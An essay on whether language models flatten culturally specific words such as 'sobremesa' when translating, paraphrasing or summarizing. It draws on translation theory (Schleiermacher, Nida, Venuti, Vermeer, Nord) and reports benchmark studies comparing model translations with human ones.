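# Do language models flatten culturally specific concepts when they summarize or translate?

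## What it means to flatten a concept

Spanish speakers have a word, *sobremesa*, for the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. English has no single word for it, so anyone translating it into English has to decide how much of the concept to convey and how. Most languages have words like this, along with kinship terms, grades of politeness and grammatical distinctions that some other languages lack. People now leave many of these decisions to neural translation systems, which learn from translated sentences, and to large language models, which learn to continue text of every kind and can translate, reword or summarize on request. The worry is that such software replaces a specific concept with a more general or more familiar one without the reader knowing. Testing for this requires some agreement on what counts as such a replacement and which losses are unavoidable.

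### What a translator can do with *sobremesa*

Traveller's *The Spanish sobremesa* describes people lingering long after the midday meal over coffee, perhaps a liqueur or a cigar, and easy conversation. For *Translating the Untranslatable*, Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a large dataset to compare six compensation strategies, which are techniques for conveying meaning that has no direct equivalent. One row uses the sentence *Disfrutaron de una sobremesa larga*, "they enjoyed a long sobremesa". The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translate it seven times, once with no special instruction and once for each strategy.

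The simplest option is to borrow the word, as in "They enjoyed a long sobremesa." This keeps the exact concept and signals that it is foreign, but a reader who doesn't know Spanish learns only that a sobremesa is something pleasant that can last a while. GPT-4o's version fixed this by keeping the Spanish word and adding in brackets that it means the time spent talking at the table after a meal. The note supplies the important missing meaning, but it turns a passing remark into an explanation and would not fit in a film subtitle.

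Paraphrase puts the meaning into ordinary English. GPT-4o's "a long meal discussion" is a poor paraphrase, since the discussion might be about the meal or take place during it. SpanishDict, an online dictionary that marks one use of the word "no direct translation", does much better with "sitting around the table talking well into the evening", which keeps the table, the talk and the length. But the English reader still can't tell that Spanish speakers have a name for this and treat it as a distinct part of the meal.

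Translating the word piece by piece (a *calque*) gives "a long over-table", which keeps the structure of the Spanish word but means almost nothing to an English reader. Calques can become familiar with use, as "long time no see" did. A translator can also substitute a custom that the reader already knows. The dataset's example of this strategy, "a long after-dinner chat", is conservative; a freer translation might have the diners linger over port. The reader would then recognize a warm, familiar habit but get a false picture of a Spanish meal. Finally, the translator can drop the concept and write "They enjoyed a long meal", which reads naturally but leaves out the conversation.

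With no instruction about strategy, GPT-4o wrote "They enjoyed a long after-dinner conversation." This is a competent sentence that keeps the talk and places it after a meal. But "after-dinner" suggests the evening to many English readers, while the habit is a midday one, and the sentence doesn't show that this is a custom with a name. That hardly matters in a hotel review, but an essay on daily life in Spain may be about the custom itself.

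### Culture-specific items and lexical gaps

A *culture-specific item* is a word or expression whose meaning depends on knowledge shared within one culture. The best-known definition comes from a 1996 essay by the translation scholar Javier Franco Aixelá. Its Portuguese version, *Itens Culturais-Específicos em Tradução* (Franco Aixelá, 2013), defines such an item by the translation problem it causes, which arises when the target readers' culture lacks the thing it refers to or gives that thing a different value. Whether a word is culture-specific therefore depends on the two cultures and on the text. The biblical lamb poses no special problem between Hebrew and English, but it does in a language whose speakers have never seen a lamb or do not associate it with innocence. "April" is culture-specific in "April is the cruellest month", which relies on the month's place in English poetry (in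 Spain and Germany, May has that place), but not when it only gives the date of a character's birthday.

An item's status also changes over time. In the Spanish translations of Dashiell Hammett's novel *The Maltese Falcon*, Franco Aixelá found that *golf* was italicized as an exotic word in 1933 but printed in plain type by 1967. *Sobremesa* may be undergoing the same change in English, since Wiktionary already records it as a borrowing.

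A *lexical gap* is a concept that one language has a word for and another can express only with a phrase. Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this definition. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, count a gap whenever the target language has no single-word equivalent, as with Japanese *komorebi*, sunlight filtering through trees. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) also accepts a fixed expression such as "elder brother" as an equivalent, and counts a gap only when the language needs a free combination such as "father's elder brother". The choice of definition affects how many gaps are counted between two languages, and therefore how hard a test built on them will be.

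Gaps and culture-specific items overlap, but either can occur without the other. Spanish has a word for April, so there is no gap, but the poem's April is still culture-specific. Korean has separate words for cooked and uncooked rice and no general word for both. This is a gap, but a translator can usually handle it without explaining anything about Korea.

### Flattening and its neighbors

*Flattening* means replacing a specific concept with a broader or more common one, without telling the reader, when the specific one could have been conveyed. Franco Aixelá's examples, mostly from the Spanish versions of *The Maltese Falcon*, include a Chesterfield that became "a sofa" and corned beef that became "slices of ham". *ACES* (2022), a collection of deliberately faulty translations for testing automatic scoring, uses "undertranslation" for choosing a more generic word, such as "vehicle" for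 "car". *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese-to-English translation, uses "neutralization" when an expression keeps its general function but loses its cultural features. *Cultural Adaptation of Menus* (2024), however, treats "neutralisation" as a legitimate technique, a paraphrase that sits between keeping the text foreign and making it local. A substitution should therefore be judged by whether the translator had a better option and whether the reader can see that something has changed, not by its label alone.

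Flattening is different from plain mistranslation and harder to catch. *Sobremesa* also appears in the Spanish for "desktop computer", and one sample sentence on SpanishDict's *la sobremesa* page places people "on the desktop with coffee". That is false, and odd enough to make a reader stop. The flattened translation, "after-dinner conversation", is roughly true and reads smoothly, so a reader who sees only the English has no reason to check it.

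Some loss is unavoidable, however skilled the translator. Dickins, in *Procedures for Translating Culturally Specific Items*, argues that moving such items between cultures necessarily involves "dislocation". Even exact repetition changes something, because a word that is ordinary in its own culture becomes exotic in another. An extreme case is a Chinese text about a man named Shi who eats lions, in which every character has the sound *shi*. An English translation can keep the story or the sound, but not both. It would be unfair to call that loss flattening, so a translation should be compared with the best version that somebody could actually have written.

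Sometimes the same model supplies that version. Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, tested current models on famous lines from Soviet comedies. In one, a kindly kindergarten director plays the wolf in a children's show and introduces himself with a rhyming couplet of mock menace. Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, translated the couplet accurately but without rhyme, which lost the nursery-rhyme comedy. After the researchers gave it a short analysis of why Russians quote the line, the model rhymed "gruff" with "stuff". The first translation lost a comic effect more than a concept, but the example shows that a flat first version is not necessarily the best a model can do.

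Franco Aixelá cites a French series of crime novels whose fixed length forced translators to condense heavily and cut references that readers would find obscure. An editor who cuts a whole dinner scene to save space omits the sobremesa in it rather than flattening it. Keeping the scene but changing the sobremesa to "dinner" is flattening, and a length limit hardly justifies it, because the borrowed word is no longer than the phrases that usually replace it. A tight limit is far more likely to rule out an explanatory note than the word itself.

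Evaluators also differ on how much a translation should convey to the reader. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) instructs annotators not to mark every omission or undertranslation as an error, since good translation often calls for "not maximum but optimal accuracy". Han and colleagues go further in one respect, listing "over-interpretation", which includes cultural explanations that the source does not contain, among their seven types of error. By that rule, the bracketed note on *sobremesa* could count as a fault, whereas Bremerman and colleagues treat it as a legitimate strategy. Training a system to avoid the errors one group marks may therefore lead it to make errors that the other group would mark.

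### One text and many texts

A reader could find any of these losses by comparing one source with one translation. *Homogenization* means that different source texts become more alike in the output, which is visible only across many texts.

Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, asked three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to translate 60 English mathematics problems into seven languages and adapt them for schoolchildren in India, Pakistan or Italy. In one Sicilian version, Sharon became Carmela and her dollars became euros. Carmela is as specific a name as Sharon, so this change alone flattened nothing. Across all 1,260 translations, however, the models kept reusing the same few names. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety with Shannon entropy, which rises with the number of different values and with how evenly they occur. Losing one bit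 is equivalent to halving the number of equally common options. Personal names lost 2.64 bits on average, which is like cutting the number of equally common names to about a sixth. The average loss over all kinds of item was only about 0.2 bits, but it appeared in all 21 combinations of language and model, and the margin of error reached zero in only two of them.

The prompt told the models to adapt the problems, so these figures do not show what happens in ordinary translation. They do show that one kind of loss can occur without the other. Translating a single "Chesterfield" as "sofa" flattens the term but homogenizes nothing. If translators turn every "Chesterfield", "ottoman" and "divan" into "sofa", they do both.

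### How a model produces a translation

Neural translation systems and large language models both write a translation one piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. At each step the system computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source text *f* and the tokens it has already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole translation *e*:

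P(e | f) = ∏ᵢ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, f)

A second rule then picks a token from the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "They enjoyed a long" the system gives a probability of 0.5 to "after" (the start of "after-dinner") and 0.1 to "sobremesa". If the rule is to take the most probable token, the reader will get "after-dinner" every time. Another common rule, beam search, keeps several partial translations and chooses the most probable one it has found. If the system instead draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, "sobremesa" will appear about one time in ten. Users can adjust that draw with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* before rescaling. At 0.7, the value Suchdev and Lovato used, the odds of "after" over "sobremesa" rise from five to one to about ten to one. A system can thus give the specific word a fair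 probability and still rarely produce it. The general word so often starts out more probable because of training, which is a separate question.

A dedicated translation system such as NLLB-200, which Han and colleagues included in their test, takes a sentence and returns a sentence. A large language model takes a prompt that can contain instructions as well as the source text, and a request to explain unfamiliar customs changes the probability of everything that follows. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the answer then depends on that reasoning too. Unless somebody asks for one, the basic procedure has no separate step for choosing between borrowing, explaining and paraphrasing, so the choice depends on which tokens the system happens to generate.

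A large language model translates, paraphrases and summarizes by the same procedure, with different instructions, but the three tasks have different requirements. A translation has to cover the whole source in a language that may lack a word for the concept. A paraphrase in the same language can keep the original word, so a lexical gap can't excuse its loss. A summary has to leave things out, and Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen point out in *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) that it is also a selection, which raises the question of what it foregrounds and for whom. If a model writes a story about lunch in Seville without a source text, the story may reveal the model's habits and stereotypes, but there is no original against which to measure a loss, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat sobremesa in someone else's text.

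### What "culture" stands for in this research

Hershcovich and colleagues describe culture as learned, shared and contested patterns of meaning and practice. Few experiments can work with a definition this rich. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) surveyed 90 studies and found that 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and found that researchers who build datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science. Much of the reason is convenience, since every text is in some language, but information about who wrote it, and for whom, is often missing.

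Treating a language as a single culture hides differences among its speakers. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a health question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires or a community health worker in rural Oaxaca. These people share most of a language but little of their setting. Models, like researchers, can overlook such differences. When Suchdev and Lovato asked for Bengali problems for pupils in India, the models used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh, in 77 of 101 cases. Using countries instead of languages to define cultures doesn't solve the problem, since a country contains many ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, as *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) points out.

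Language is a reasonable unit of analysis for lexical gaps, which depend on whether a language has a word for something, but a poor one for culture-specific items, which depend on what a particular group of readers knows. GPT-4o's note on *sobremesa* begins "In Spanish culture", although people in Mexico and Argentina also have sobremesas, and Traveller reports that in Spain the custom now survives mostly on weekends and holidays.

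## What fidelity to a source text requires

In his letter to the Romans, Paul tells his readers to greet one another with a holy kiss. J. B. Phillips's mid-twentieth-century translation into everyday English has them "give one another a hearty handshake all around". This counts as flattening, since English has the word "kiss" and a footnote could have explained the custom. But Paul wanted congregations to greet each other warmly, and Phillips's readers could do that with a handshake without embarrassment. Whether the translation is unfaithful depends on what a translator owes the source, and theorists disagree widely about that.

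### Moving the reader or moving the author

*Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge* (Pym, 1995) traces many later theories of translation to a lecture that the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher gave in Berlin on 24 June 1813. In the lecture, *On the Different Methods of Translating*, Schleiermacher argued that a translator must either bring the reader to the author or bring the author to the reader. The first method keeps Paul's kiss and requires English readers to learn what it meant, while the second has Paul write as if he were a modern Englishman. Schleiermacher insisted that translators keep to one method, because mixing them moves readers back and forth between two worlds.

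Schleiermacher preferred to move the reader toward the author. To write what the Roman historian Tacitus would have written as a German, he argued, a translator would have to remove everything Tacitus owed to growing up with Latin and replace it with whatever growing up with German would have given him. Nobody can do this, and if thought depends on language as closely as Schleiermacher believed, the result would no longer be Tacitus's thought. The argument is strong against reinventing a whole author but much weaker against Phillips, who changed one greeting. Schleiermacher also held that moving the reader works only where people already want foreign books and the target language is flexible enough. He left business dealings to interpreters, since the words there mostly refer to plain facts and objects.

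*Principles of Correspondence* (Nida, 1964) illustrates *dynamic equivalence* with Phillips's translation of a "holy kiss" as a handshake. Under this approach, new readers should relate to the message in much the same way as the first readers did. Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation, described the aim as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message". Where people have never seen snow, "white as snow" can become "white as egret feathers". *Formal equivalence* instead follows the form and content of the source. It translates a term the same way each time and leaves idioms literal, so the kiss stays and a footnote explains it. Nida accepted this approach for suitable audiences. Someone reading Plato in English, for example, may need one fixed word for each key term to follow the philosophy.

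Some passages can't be worded naturally in translation. Paul asks the Corinthians whether nature itself does not teach that long hair disgraces a man. Nida reported that Jivaro men in Ecuador generally wore their hair long and the women cut theirs short. A translator can't make the verse fit Jivaro life and can only add a note. Nida concluded that the choice of translation depends on the message, the purpose and the audience, and that the question "Is this a good translation?" will always have several valid answers.

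The British theorist Peter Newmark doubted that translators could reproduce a text's original effect. Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, quotes Newmark's 1981 verdict that equivalent effect is "illusory", and gives the example of Homer, whose modern readers cannot respond to a page as Greek listeners did to a performance. Newmark instead distinguished *semantic translation*, which gives the exact meaning in context as closely as the target language's grammar allows, from *communicative translation*, which tries to come near the original effect. The French sign *chien méchant* is "bad dog!" in a semantic translation and "beware of the dog!" in a communicative one, and only the second would work as a warning sign. Munday says that semantic translation tends to overtranslate, while communicative translation is smoother and more conventional and tends to undertranslate. Flattening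 is therefore a predictable result of communicative translation, which is a reasonable method, and is not always a sign of incompetence.

Newmark (1991), in *Translation as Means or End*, later merged the two methods into a sliding scale, on which the more important the language of a text is, the more closely a translator should follow it. The rule applies to single words as well as whole books. A travel article may be routine prose and still contain a word, such as *sobremesa*, that deserves exact treatment. Judging importance is the hard part, and for Newmark importance could come from the client's requirements or the text itself.

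Reviewers have usually applied a simpler test, whether the translation reads fluently. Venuti (1995), in *The Translator's Invisibility*, sampled fifty years of British and American reviews, which consistently praised translations that read like original English and faulted those that sounded translated. Venuti, an American scholar and translator, argued that fluency makes readers forget the translator and take one person's interpretation for the author's own words. A reader of Phillips, for example, will assume that Paul recommended a handshake. Venuti developed Schleiermacher's two options into domestication, which makes a text read as if it came from the target culture, and foreignization, which keeps its foreignness visible. He recommended that English-language translators use foreignization to resist the dominance of English, and Nida was one of the main theorists he criticized.

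Domestication can make a text more technical instead of simpler. Freud's word for slips of the tongue and similar errors, *Fehlleistung*, is a fairly simple German compound. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim would have translated it as "faulty achievement". The standard English edition uses "parapraxis", a learned term that looks odd in a passage where names "go out of my head". Freud's translators made him sound more technical than he did in German because they wanted English readers to see him as a scientist.

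Foreignization has drawbacks too. A page full of italicized words can make ordinary life look exotic, and it shuts out people without the time or schooling to work through it. Nida distinguished the reading abilities of children, new literates, average adults and specialists, and an unexplained foreign term helps few of them except the specialists. Venuti conceded that foreignization also has an agenda, and that the translator constructs what seems "foreign" in a translation. A short gloss answers much of the complaint about exclusion. The charge of exoticism is harder to answer, but it depends largely on which words a translator leaves foreign. Keeping *sobremesa* while translating *mesa* as "table" does little to make Spain look strange. A translator who domesticates can similarly answer the charge of concealment by telling readers what has changed.

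### Losses that nobody chose

In a 1985 essay reprinted in *The Translation Studies Reader* (Venuti, 2012), the French translator Antoine Berman listed twelve "deforming tendencies" that he believed affect every translator, mostly unconsciously. Several come close to flattening, such as choosing the more general of two nouns, spelling out what the author left vague, and replacing a vivid word with a plain one. Berman wrote that translating the Peruvian *chuchumeca* as the ordinary French word for "whore" keeps the meaning but loses the word's sound and flavor. Gideon Toury, an Israeli scholar, later proposed a related "law of growing standardization".

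Checking a translation sentence by sentence would miss the loss of vocabulary in one of Berman's examples. The Argentine novelist Roberto Arlt used three words for a face, *semblante*, *rostro* and *cara*. A translator can correctly turn any one of them into "face", but if all three become "face", the novel loses some of its variety. Berman also noticed that a translation can grow longer while its vocabulary gets poorer, because translators add explanatory words as they drop distinctive ones, so length is a poor guide to how much of the source has survived.

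Berman wanted translators to resist by staying close to the letter of the work. He even objected to ready-made equivalents for idioms. If the French version of Conrad's *Typhoon* replaced Bedlam, the London asylum, with the French asylum of Charenton, and treated every similar phrase the same way, Conrad's characters would think in French images. Berman called his list provisional and based it on his experience translating literary prose into French, not on counts. *L'Éthique du traduire* (2001) describes how he later stopped dividing translations into good and bad, and asked translators to aim for a work of art that is still an "offering" to the source. Neither standard helps much in translating an instruction manual.

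The three faces also show that a verdict on fidelity can change with the size of the unit. Venuti (2025), in *Theses on Translation*, argues that evaluators delude themselves about this. Their concept of equivalence fixes the unit in advance, whether it is a word, a chapter or the entire text. An evaluator who checks words will pass a translation that an evaluator who compares whole novels would fail.

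### Purpose and loyalty

German theorist Hans Vermeer's *skopos* theory, named after a Greek word for "aim", holds that every translation has a purpose, that the purpose should decide how to translate, and that clients should state it as fully as they can. His 1989 account, also in Venuti's anthology, ends with a story from an old French textbook. Someone leaves money to two nephews and folds the will while the ink is still wet. The ink blots, so nobody can tell whether one word in the bequest is *deux*, "two", or *d'eux*, "of them". With *deux* each nephew inherits 200,000 francs, and with *d'eux* only 100,000.

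An ambiguous will can have more than one right translation, depending on its use. If a German court has to decide the case, the translator should explain both readings in a note. If the same will is a minor incident in a novel, a note would interrupt the story, and the translator would do better to invent a similar ambiguity in German, perhaps with an ambiguous comma in the figure.

Vermeer complained that people took his theory as a license for free adaptation. He considered the closest possible imitation of the source a legitimate purpose, and thought that translators who claim just to translate "what is in the source text" have adopted that purpose without saying so. This reply makes the theory hard to refute but also rather thin, since no translation could count against it. Its useful claim is that a translation may have a different purpose from its source, so several different translations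 of the same source can be justified.

The theory can also justify a misleading translation. Suppose the nephews hire the translator and want the court to see only the larger sum. A translation that leaves out the blot serves their purpose well. Christiane Nord, a German theorist who accepted most of Vermeer's approach, responded to this problem by adding *loyalty*. She used fidelity to mean a relation between two texts, and loyalty to mean the translator's responsibility to the author, the client and the readers. A loyal translator may move far from the wording of the source, but must not make authors appear to say things they didn't intend, or leave readers who expect a close translation unaware that they have a loose one.

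Loyalty requires the translator to report the blot, because the judge expects to learn what is on the paper. It gives less guidance when the author is dead and the parties disagree about what the author meant. Even then, the translator can present the dispute to the court instead of settling it privately.

### Whether anything is untranslatable

The French philosopher Barbara Cassin edited a dictionary of European philosophical terms (2004), which appeared in English as the *Dictionary of Untranslatables* (2014). One entry covers the Russian *pravda*, which means both truth and justice. Cassin calls such words untranslatable because people never stop translating them and no version is final, not because they can't be translated. Emily Apter, an American scholar of comparative literature who helped edit the English edition, made the idea more political in *Against World Literature* (2013).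 She criticized teachers and publishers for assuming that literature passes easily from one language to another, and for neglecting what is hard to translate.

Newmark held that people can say more or less anything in any language, and often have to. *Sobremesa* supports his view, since a few sentences can tell an English reader who stays at the table, when, and what they do there. Schleiermacher had earlier thought that this kind of paraphrase keeps the content, with limited precision, but loses the impression that the original made. He compared paraphrasers to people who treat words as mathematical symbols and add or subtract until the values match.

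The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A paragraph can explain that *pravda* means both truth and justice, but it can't replace the word in a slogan, where a Russian reader understands both meanings at once. Calling a word untranslatable is reasonable if it means that no short equivalent conveys the same meaning, but misleading if it suggests that foreigners can't understand the concept. It also doesn't excuse a translator who uses something vaguer without explanation.

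W. V. Quine, an American philosopher, raised a different doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits speakers of an unknown language, who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing won't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that one?" would help only if the linguist already knew how to say "same", and a rival translator could keep a different meaning for "gavagai" by also translating "same" differently. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do and still disagree, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, in physics as much as in translation.

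Even if Quine was right, his argument doesn't justify flattened translations, because his rival manuals agree about all observable behavior, while Spanish speakers would use "a long meal" and "a long sobremesa" differently. If a family ate in silence for three hours and then went to bed, they would agree that it had a long meal but deny that it had a long sobremesa. This is evidence that the English phrase has lost part of the meaning.

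### Why fidelity depends on purpose

Most of these theories lead toward the same argument:

1. Languages encode different things.
2. Where they differ, no single sentence in the target language keeps everything in the source sentence.
3. Fidelity therefore has to rank what a translator keeps.
4. The right ranking depends on what the translation is for.

The first premise is the safest. Languages have different gaps, and, as the linguist Roman Jakobson observed, they differ in what they require speakers to convey. The fact that a translator can always add a note is a weak objection to the second premise, because a note makes a light remark heavy, and the lightness was part of the source. A railway timetable is a better counterexample, since a translator can convey everything in it that any passenger wants. But judging the translation by what passengers want already assumes that platform numbers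 matter more than the rhythm of the prose.

A strict literalist who rejects the third step and defines fidelity as preserving literal meaning is still using a ranking, with literal meaning at the top. That ranking fails for the blotted will, where the court needs to know about the spelling. In a 1993 essay included in Venuti's anthology, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave a deeper reason why literary translation can't be perfect. There is no complete list of things for it to achieve, because readers keep finding new features of a text that matter to them.

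The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Newmark thought some words can be important because of the text itself, and Venuti would not let a publisher's wish for easy reading settle the matter. Both objections have force. A purpose can rank a source's features, but it can't create or remove them; the blot is on the will no matter who pays for the translation. A purpose also doesn't entitle anyone to mislead the reader. With these two limits, the premise holds up well, because without a purpose we can't say which of Vermeer's two German wills is better.

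### Testimony, subtitles and field notes

Suppose an asylum applicant says that soldiers came "when the millet was in", and the interpreter tells the official "in October". This is natural English and may well be right. But if the applicant's written statement says November, the official now sees a contradiction that the applicant did not make. The official has to judge the applicant's account, and its vagueness matters as much as its facts. The interpreter should have kept the phrase and let the official ask when the millet is harvested.

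Newmark would have reached the same conclusion by considering the type of text. According to the Open University's *Semantic vs communicative translation part 3*, he held that personal writing needs semantic translation because its "intimate flavour" matters more than its effect on the reader. The case also shows why Nord's addition is necessary, since the authority that hires the interpreter may be content with a quick, tidy account, but a mistake would harm the applicant.

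A film subtitle has two short lines and a few seconds on screen. Newmark considered cultural equivalents such as "stew" for *paella* usually inaccurate, but useful in the cinema because they work immediately. If a Spanish host tells the guests not to rush off and miss the *sobremesa*, "Stay and talk a while" is a good subtitle. The audience can see the table and the coffee and hear the Spanish word, so they lose little, even though a critic comparing only the two scripts would record a loss. In a documentary about Spanish customs, though, the same subtitle would omit the custom that the film is meant to explain.

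Ethnographers, who study how a community lives, need almost the opposite kind of translation. Nida pointed out that a storyteller among the San Blas people of Panama may want only to amuse an audience, while an ethnographer who translates the story wants to show how San Blas people think. Appiah's *thick translation* suits that purpose because it uses annotations and glosses to place a text in its linguistic and cultural setting. One of his examples is a proverb of the Akan people of West Africa, which says roughly that when something troubles the Akan, the people of Gonja play the brékété drum to it. An English reader can't tell whether the drumming is for mourning, war or pleasure. Appiah's note explains that the brékété accompanies dancing.

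Appiah hoped that such notes would teach American students to respect other people based on knowledge of them, instead of tolerating them without looking closely. He added that teaching the same proverbs in Africa would be a different task, so the right notes also depend on the reader. Notes don't remove every problem, because the ethnographer still decides what needs explaining, and the people described may have no chance to correct the English. In a 1986 essay that Venuti quotes, the anthropologist Talal Asad warned of unequal "tendencies and pressures in the languages of dominated and dominant societies".

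Field notes are also a hard test for the argument from purpose, because ethnographers often don't know yet how they will use them. A distinction that looks trivial in the first month may turn out to organize the whole society. Since a later editor can cut an unneeded gloss but can't restore a concept that nobody recorded, an unknown purpose is a reason to keep more of the source. It makes sense for ethnographers to write down the original word next to the translation and keep as many distinctions as possible.

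### When a machine doesn't know the purpose

People who paste a text into a translation system often don't say what the translation is for. Vermeer thought a translator could usually infer this from the situation, since an article about an astronomical discovery is presumably for astronomers and a company's letter for the company's own use. A language model can make similar inferences from the text it receives. A French will, however, doesn't show whether the German translation is for a judge or a reader of novels.

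The older theories suggest different things to check in the output. A system that writes "sobremesa" on one page and "after-dinner chat" on another fails Schleiermacher's demand for consistency. Newmark's scale requires a system to treat one word in a routine paragraph as more important than the rest, and Berman's list calls for checks across a whole book. Nida (1964), in *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations*, measured efficiency by "the maximal reception for the minimum effort of decoding". A developer who rewarded a system for this alone would encourage it to replace kisses with handshakes. Nida's other two criteria were comprehension of the author's intent and equivalence of response, but a user who does not know the source language cannot judge either by reading the output.

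Venuti's worry about the invisible translator becomes more serious when a translation has no named translator. Nord's loyalty is a responsibility between people, so it falls on the developers who set the defaults and on anyone who publishes the result. Neither can meet it without some idea of who will read the text. Users can state a purpose in the prompt, and experiments have tested prompts that name a particular strategy. Without a stated purpose, the ethnographer's practice is a better default than the subtitler's: keeping the specific term, adding a few words of explanation, and mentioning any substitution. The result would be clumsy for a menu or a joke, but users can see that and ask for something lighter, whereas they would have no reason to question a rendering like "a long meal".

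Paraphrase raises the same questions within one language. Schleiermacher remarked that people of different classes or temperaments often have to translate for each other, and that we sometimes have to translate even our own words. Newmark called paraphrase the loosest translation procedure because it removes difficulties by generalizing. A person who asks a model to reword an English paragraph about the sobremesa usually wants new sentences with the same content, so the model has no reason to generalize.

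A summary has to be more selective than a translation, and Vermeer's theory suits it well because what to leave out depends on the summary's purpose. A one-page summary of Arlt's novel can use one word for "face" or not mention faces at all. A one-sentence summary of the will leaves much less room for choice. "Each nephew receives 200,000 francs" is fluent, but it assumes an answer to the question in the lawsuit. An accurate summary has to use most of its words to explain the blot: each nephew receives either 100,000 or 200,000 francs, depending on whether one mark is an apostrophe.

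## Words and expressions without a direct equivalent

The Chinese expression *xiang bobo*, a fragrant hot bun, can describe a person everybody wants. It appears in the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, had eight language models translate the line into Japanese, and none kept the image of the bun. Some used a Japanese idiom for being in great demand, and others just called the person popular. The line is one of 500 in their test, enough to show which kinds of expression the models handled worst and how far they fell short of a human translator.

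### A Chinese classic in Japanese

Four Chinese graduate students picked passages from each of the novel's 120 chapters, and four Japanese graduate students narrowed them down to 500, with 100 in each of five categories based on Nida's. The categories are ecology (such as a tea from Lu'an), religion (a day of fasting), material culture (a cloak of duck feathers), society (a family's visit to kowtow) and linguistics (idioms, proverbs and riddles). Wang and Di chose Japanese because its readers share a good deal of culture with Chinese readers. For example, a translator can render the novel's court of the dead as the court of Yama, who judges souls in both traditions, while a Western reader would think of Hades or purgatory.

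The human benchmark was a published translation by Ito Sohei, who worked on it for nearly fifty years, revised it four times and added many notes. Eight Chinese and eight Japanese raters, half of them graduate students and half professors, saw each passage with nine Japanese versions in shuffled order, without being told which was Ito's. They gave every version an overall score from 1 to 5. The other eight versions came from OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off. These models date from late 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

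| Category | Ito's translation | Best model | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material culture | 4.39 | 4.13 (o4-mini) | 3.87 |
| Ecology | 4.33 | 4.09 (o4-mini) | 3.82 |
| Religion | 4.23 | 3.90 (o4-mini) | 3.64 |
| Linguistics | 4.17 | 3.71 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 3.47 |
| Society | 4.23 | 3.68 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 3.40 |
| All passages | 4.27 | 3.89 (o4-mini) | 3.64 |

On this scale, a 4 means generally good with minor shortcomings, and a 3 means noticeable problems. The best model came within about a quarter of a point of Ito on clothes, food and plants, but trailed by about half a point on idioms and social life. Idioms were hard for Ito too, who scored lowest on them. The social passages are better evidence of a weakness in the models, because Ito did as well on them as on religion, while the models did clearly worse. Wang and Di attribute this to etiquette and honorifics,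 which depend on who is speaking to whom. But the passages in this category averaged only about 25 tokens, and Ito knew the whole novel. If the models were given only the passage, some of the gap reflects missing context rather than a lack of skill.

The raters also scored accuracy, fluency, cultural appropriateness and readability separately. The models averaged 3.80 for accuracy and for fluency, and about 3.6 for the other two. o4-mini was the most accurate and fluent, but came third for cultural appropriateness and for readability, where GPT-4.1 was first. So a good general translator may not be the best choice for a text full of customs and sayings.

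Reasoning before answering made no clear difference to scores. Qwen3 scored 0.35 points higher with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.46 points lower than DeepSeek-V3. Wang and Di report that reasoning models more often added material that was not in the source. Qwen3 did so in 9.5% of translations and DeepSeek-V3 in 2.7%. However, they count Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reasoning model in that comparison and as a non-reasoning model elsewhere, which makes the pattern less certain.

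Mistranslation was by far the most common type of error. The three best models mistranslated between 25% and 36% of the passages and made no obvious error in 55% to 58%. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated 53%. For most models, additions, omissions and untranslated words together accounted for less than 15%. These counts don't measure how often the models flattened a concept, because the scheme has no category for flattening. "Undertranslation", which in *ACES* means choosing too general a word, here means copying source words into the translation. A rater who saw "popular" in place of the bun could have recorded an omission or no error.

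### The bun, the lampstand and the porridge

Ito translated the bun literally and added in brackets that it means a popular person. o4-mini wrote, in effect, "He's become popular again, and everyone tries to get hold of him but can't." Wang and Di argue that "popular" also weakens the idea of people competing for someone. The word alone does, but o4-mini's full sentence keeps that idea, as does Claude Sonnet 4's, in which people fight over the person. The models that wrote "popular" still flattened the expression, because they dropped its homely comparison with food when Ito needed only a few extra characters to keep it. GPT-4.1 instead used a lively Japanese idiom, which domesticates the expression but hardly makes it more general.

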